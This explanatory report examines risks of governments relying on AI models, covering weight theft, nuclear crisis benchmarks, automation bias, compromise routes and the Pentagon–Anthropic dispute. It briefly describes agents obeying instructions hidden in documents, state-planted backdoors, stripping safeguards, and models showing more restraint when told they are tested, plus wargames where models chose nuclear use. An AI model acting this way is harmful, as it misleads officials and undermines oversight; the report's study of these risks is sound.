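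### Stolen weights

A thief who copied a model's weights would have the model itself, including everything it learned in pretraining, without asking it millions of questions. The 2026 accusations are about collecting a model's answers, and neither Anthropic nor the three agencies accuse the Chinese companies of taking weights. Axios mentions the 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer over AI trade secrets, but the files in that case described Google's chips and data centres.

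The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte. A connection of one gigabit per second could transmit them in about two and a quarter hours. A developer can make the weights much harder to steal by limiting how much data may leave the computers that hold them and how many employees can reach them. It cannot protect the model's answers in the same way, because it has to send them to customers to earn money.

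Stealing a model's weights would also give a rival the best conditions for distillation. With the weights on its own computers, it could read the teacher's full list of probabilities at every step and train a student by the original method, with no provider to alter the answers, hide the reasoning or close the account. It could also remove the safeguards directly, as Anthropic's researchers did with GLM-5.3. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model, and the stolen copy would not improve when the developer released a new version. Trade secret law would also clearly apply, and the thief could not defend breaking into the victim's computers by pointing to the victim's own training practices.

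## Risks for governments and armed forces that rely on models

Once a government has a capable model, it has to decide what to trust it with. The stakes are highest in an international crisis, when leaders have little time and bad advice could help start a war. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model can still affect such a decision if it summarises the intelligence or drafts the options. According to Caballero and Jenkins, by 2024 thousands of analysts across all 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA tool that summarises public material. The Marine Corps had also worked with Scale AI on Hermes, a model that helps with military planning.

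### How a simulated crisis works

Researchers study the advice models give by presenting them with invented crises. The simplest method is to describe a dispute and pose a multiple-choice question about what one side should do next. A wargame is more elaborate because the players make several moves. A model can take the place of human players or play against another model.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's next move, and then chooses a public signal and a private action, which need not match. The options range from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides move at once. To simulate accidents, the software occasionally replaces an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knows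 it was an accident.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident rule escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. No model picked any of the eight options for concession or surrender.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. The highest level it reached in a typical game rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. It won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight with one. The wins alone are weak evidence. If deadlines made no difference, the chance that all four open-ended games would be among its six losses is

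$$\frac{\binom{6}{4}}{\binom{12}{4}}=\frac{15}{495}\approx 0.03$$

and a split this lopsided in either direction would occur about 6 per cent of the time. The jump from 175 to 900 is harder to put down to luck. However, Payne points out that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

The set-up also encouraged aggression. The models were playing to win, one of the two leaders had a risk-tolerant profile, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, which Claude cited as a reason to press ahead. Payne's study had no human players, so the 95 per cent figure cannot show whether models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons under these rules.

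### The country a model advises

In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven models from 2024 on 400 expert-written scenarios. They produced 66,473 questions by swapping different countries into the roles. They came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, which works with the Pentagon on language models and so stands to benefit from more testing.

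When the only choices were force or no force, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the smallest Llama model recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, Russia or India. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the least aggressive.

The same two organisations' 2026 nuclear benchmark has 151 scenarios. Eight newer models answered every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In crisis scenarios, the share of answers in which the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose use less than 2 per cent of the time.

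The rate was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States, the lowest of the nine countries. This is roughly the reverse of the 2025 result, in which the United States and Britain got the most aggressive advice. The two benchmarks used different models and covered different weapons, so the results do not contradict each other, but they do show that a bias measured on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Some of the differences between countries may also be sensible, since Pakistan's real strategy includes an early nuclear threat, and a quarter of sampled answers about China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

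### Small changes in the question

Models often gave different answers when asked the nuclear benchmark's questions again. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and DeepSeek did so on 42 per cent. An official who asked DeepSeek a question once could not tell whether another run would have changed the recommendation from nuclear to non-nuclear, or the reverse.

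Free-text advice varies too. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models to advise an American president in a crisis over Taiwan. They scored how far pairs of answers differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. For comparison, they altered other texts and found that swapping in synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, while changing the meaning gave 0.37. All five models produced advice that differed by more than wording alone would explain. For most models, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than random sampling did at the usual temperature.

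The language of the prompt can matter even more. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes a board game in which only the model's side has nuclear weapons and a launch wins at once, with no retaliation. The instructions do not mention civilians or morality. When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of 30 English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Touchent then kept the prompt in English but varied the language in which Claude had to reason. Claude launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese, so a poor translation of the prompt cannot explain the gap. Five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition, whatever the language.

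Telling a model that it is being tested can also change its answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be, as a country's leader, to start a full-scale war to change another government's policy. The average score was 20.7 out of 100. It fell to 7.3 when he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", and every model's score went down. The chance of success had the largest effect on the scores of 17 models before the sentence was added. Afterward, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12, mainly because the chance of success had less effect than before. A ministry that openly tests a model before buying it may therefore see more restraint than its officers will get later, though the result does not show that any model was deceiving anyone.

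### Comparisons with human players

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame in which 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, responded to a confrontation near Taiwan where an American AI-enabled weapon misfires and kills Chinese sailors. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated whole teams in the same game. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 16 of the 21 actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, the rates for an action that about half of the teams choose could differ by up to 18 percentage points without the difference being statistically significant.

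The models also simulated people poorly. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices, and the simulated players hardly argued with each other. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing listed the president's priorities, which were to protect American troops, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalation, in that order.

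*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with groups of students in four simulations, including one about Taiwan and one about Greenland. Each group played a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round. The models picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random picks would match 17 to 33 per cent of the time, about the same as the second-round agreement.

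The researchers suggest that models' choices match people's less closely as a crisis becomes more complex. But their published prompt has the model choose for both rounds in one reply, while the students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again. That difference could explain much of the drop in agreement.

In games of this kind, researchers can test whether a detail changes a model's choice by varying it and holding the rest constant. The games are worse at showing what a model would recommend to a real official, who can ask follow-up questions, consult other people and reject every option. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their nuclear questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and in all 14 they proposed conditional cooperation. A model that seemed to oppose arms control may therefore just not have been offered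 the answer it would have chosen.

### How people treat a machine's advice

The risk of relying on a model also depends on how people respond to its advice. They may accept a machine's advice too easily, which researchers call automation bias, or reject good advice because it came from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after dismissing a computer system that had identified it correctly.

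In one experiment, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identified a target, read advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and then decided whether to change their answer. The cadets adjusted their trust to the quality of the advice better than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. This is mildly reassuring, but the cadets were volunteers with time to think, the task was to recognise a target, not judge a strategy, and one of the researchers works at West Point. The paper on this experiment also cites earlier work in which people made more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with an erratic one, so better models could make officers less careful.

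Speed adds to the problem. Kahn and colleagues report that in the war with Iran, US Central Command used Maven, a targeting system that combines computer vision with data from many sources, to give commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Officers can use some of the time saved to check the advice, or they can attack more targets.

### How a compromised model could reach an official

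A government can depend on a language model even if its officials never open a chatbot. A ministry might buy a model service, use a product with an open-weight model inside it, have a coding tool write its software, or let an agent read its files. The evidence of harm is much stronger for some of these uses than for others.

| Route | What could go wrong | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bought service | The provider refuses a task, withdraws the model or exposes data | Seen in use |
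| Open-weight model inside a product | The model repeats its home government's views | Seen in use, though the effect on officials is unknown |
| Agent with access to files | It obeys instructions hidden in a document | Shown in tests |
| Coding tool | It writes insecure code for certain clients | Shown in tests |
| Any of them | A state has planted a hidden backdoor | Only argued for released models |

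Bought model services have already failed in documented ways. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek exposed sensitive Chinese and Russian data when they passed their customers' requests to Claude. When Claude Fable was shut down in June 2026, any foreign ministry relying on it lost access because of a decision made in Washington. A provider could also mistake a ministry that sends automated requests all day for someone trying to copy the model, and deliberately give it worse answers.

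Governments and armed forces use open-weight models developed in other countries. Singapore's national AI programme built a 2025 version of SEA-LION, its model for Southeast Asian languages, on Alibaba's Qwen. Caballero and Jenkins describe a US Air Force prototype for writing flight test documents that ran partly on the Falcon models, developed by a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi. Since suppliers often don't have to say which model they built on, a ministry may buy a product built on a Chinese model without knowing it. Nobody has shown that the slant of such a model changed an official decision.

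The best evidence on agents and coding tools comes from the CAISI and CrowdStrike tests, which used invented offices and clients. Anthropic's experiment with analysts showed that a coding tool can also influence a decision even when the code has no flaws.

A deliberate backdoor would be the most serious of these risks, but so far the evidence for it comes only from models that researchers themselves poisoned.

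### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also lose access to a model because of a dispute with a company in its own country. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

On 3 March 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The declaration let the department keep Anthropic's products out of its contractors' work as well as its own. Anthropic sued in two courts.

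In August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic and issued a permanent injunction. The court found that one of the two laws, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system, did not apply to the company. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

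On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the declaration under the other law, which covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a product. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority therefore did not need to find hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malice. The majority also found that the government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. The two courts drew opposite conclusions about the government's motive from essentially the same record.

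*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the label. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that soldiers could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Anthropic had since fixed the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that, after delivery, the company could tamper with ClaudeGov, its version for government. The court still considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could supply updates.

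This reasoning could apply to almost any supplier, since every developer decides in training what its model will refuse. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could use the law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with military needs. The department's concern is legitimate, because a commander cannot plan around a tool that may refuse an order. But its remedy also took a leading model away from its own contractors and makes other companies less likely to insist on limits that some voters and soldiers may want.

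The exclusion remains in force. The department set 30 September as its deadline for ending all work with Anthropic, but contractors have to remove the company's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's ruling.

### Bans and national models

The quickest way to avoid a foreign model is to ban it. In February 2025 Australia barred DeepSeek's products from government devices, and Taiwan told its government agencies not to use them. These bans are easy to announce, and they stop officials from typing confidential material into a service subject to Chinese law. But they miss Chinese open-weight models built into other companies' software unless suppliers have to declare which models they used. They also deprive officials of some of the best models that a ministry can run on its own computers. Banning models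 by country of origin doesn't remove Chinese state media from the training data of American models.

Some American forces have also been wary of domestic products. According to Caballero and Jenkins, the US Space Force temporarily banned all generative AI for official work in October 2023 because it worried about sensitive data. A blanket ban protects more information than a ban on one country's products, but it leaves staff without the tools.

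Several governments and public institutions are paying for "sovereign" models, which a country builds or controls itself. Switzerland's two federal technology institutes and its national supercomputing centre released one called Apertus in 2025, with open weights and documentation of the training data. Such a model lets a government influence what text it is trained on and what it refuses to do, and no foreign company can withdraw it. It may also work better than foreign models in a language with few speakers. But few countries will spend enough every year to keep up with the leading developers, so a national model will usually be weaker than the best commercial ones.

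Adapting a foreign open-weight model is much cheaper than training one from scratch, but the country inherits whatever the original developer put into it. Building a model for a country's own users doesn't guarantee reliable answers either. Lapa, for example, was built for Ukrainian users but did badly on Russian propaganda claims. A government that controls its own model can also slant it, and its citizens may dislike that as much as a foreign slant.

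### Several languages and several models

Testing a model in several languages costs little compared with building one, and it can reveal a slant, or sometimes a safeguard, that an English test would miss. Touchent's results show that using another language does not always make a model more cautious. In the scenario where a launch was unnecessary, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 per cent of English runs and 13 per cent of Japanese ones, but in every French and Portuguese run. A ministry should therefore test the languages its staff use, as well as the language in which the model reasons. The nuclear benchmark has 9,514 questions, each run five times, which makes 47,570 answers per model. Covering four languages would take about 190,000 answers, plus people to check the translations.

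Asking several models the same question can catch an error that only one of them makes. Suppose each of three models gives dangerous advice 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two of them will be wrong together

$$3(0.1)^2(0.9)+(0.1)^3=0.028$$

or 2.8 per cent of the time. If they always make the same errors, the figure stays at 10 per cent, and their agreement gives false confidence.

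Models that learned from much the same web text will share some errors, and a model trained on another's answers will probably share more. Solopova and colleagues found slightly more agreement among the six models than among the models and students together. In the nuclear benchmark, seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often for North Korea. Disagreement between models is therefore more informative than agreement, because an official can use it to see which questions need a human expert.

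Contracts with several suppliers also protect a government from losing its only model, which would have happened in 2026 to a department that used only Claude. However, more companies then see the government's questions, and its security staff have more products to check.

### Running open weights locally

A ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own computers is protected from most of the failures of commercial services. It can also repeat a test months later on exactly the same weights, which is rarely possible with those services. But it has to buy the hardware, employ people who can run it, and accept a model some months behind the best closed ones, or further behind if it insists on an American one.

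A ministry that downloads a model and runs it itself would still get any official slant or hidden backdoor the model contains. It also takes over the security work that a provider would otherwise do, such as filtering planted instructions out of incoming documents. Cutting the model off from the internet stops a hijacked agent from leaking files, but the agent can still give an officer bad advice.
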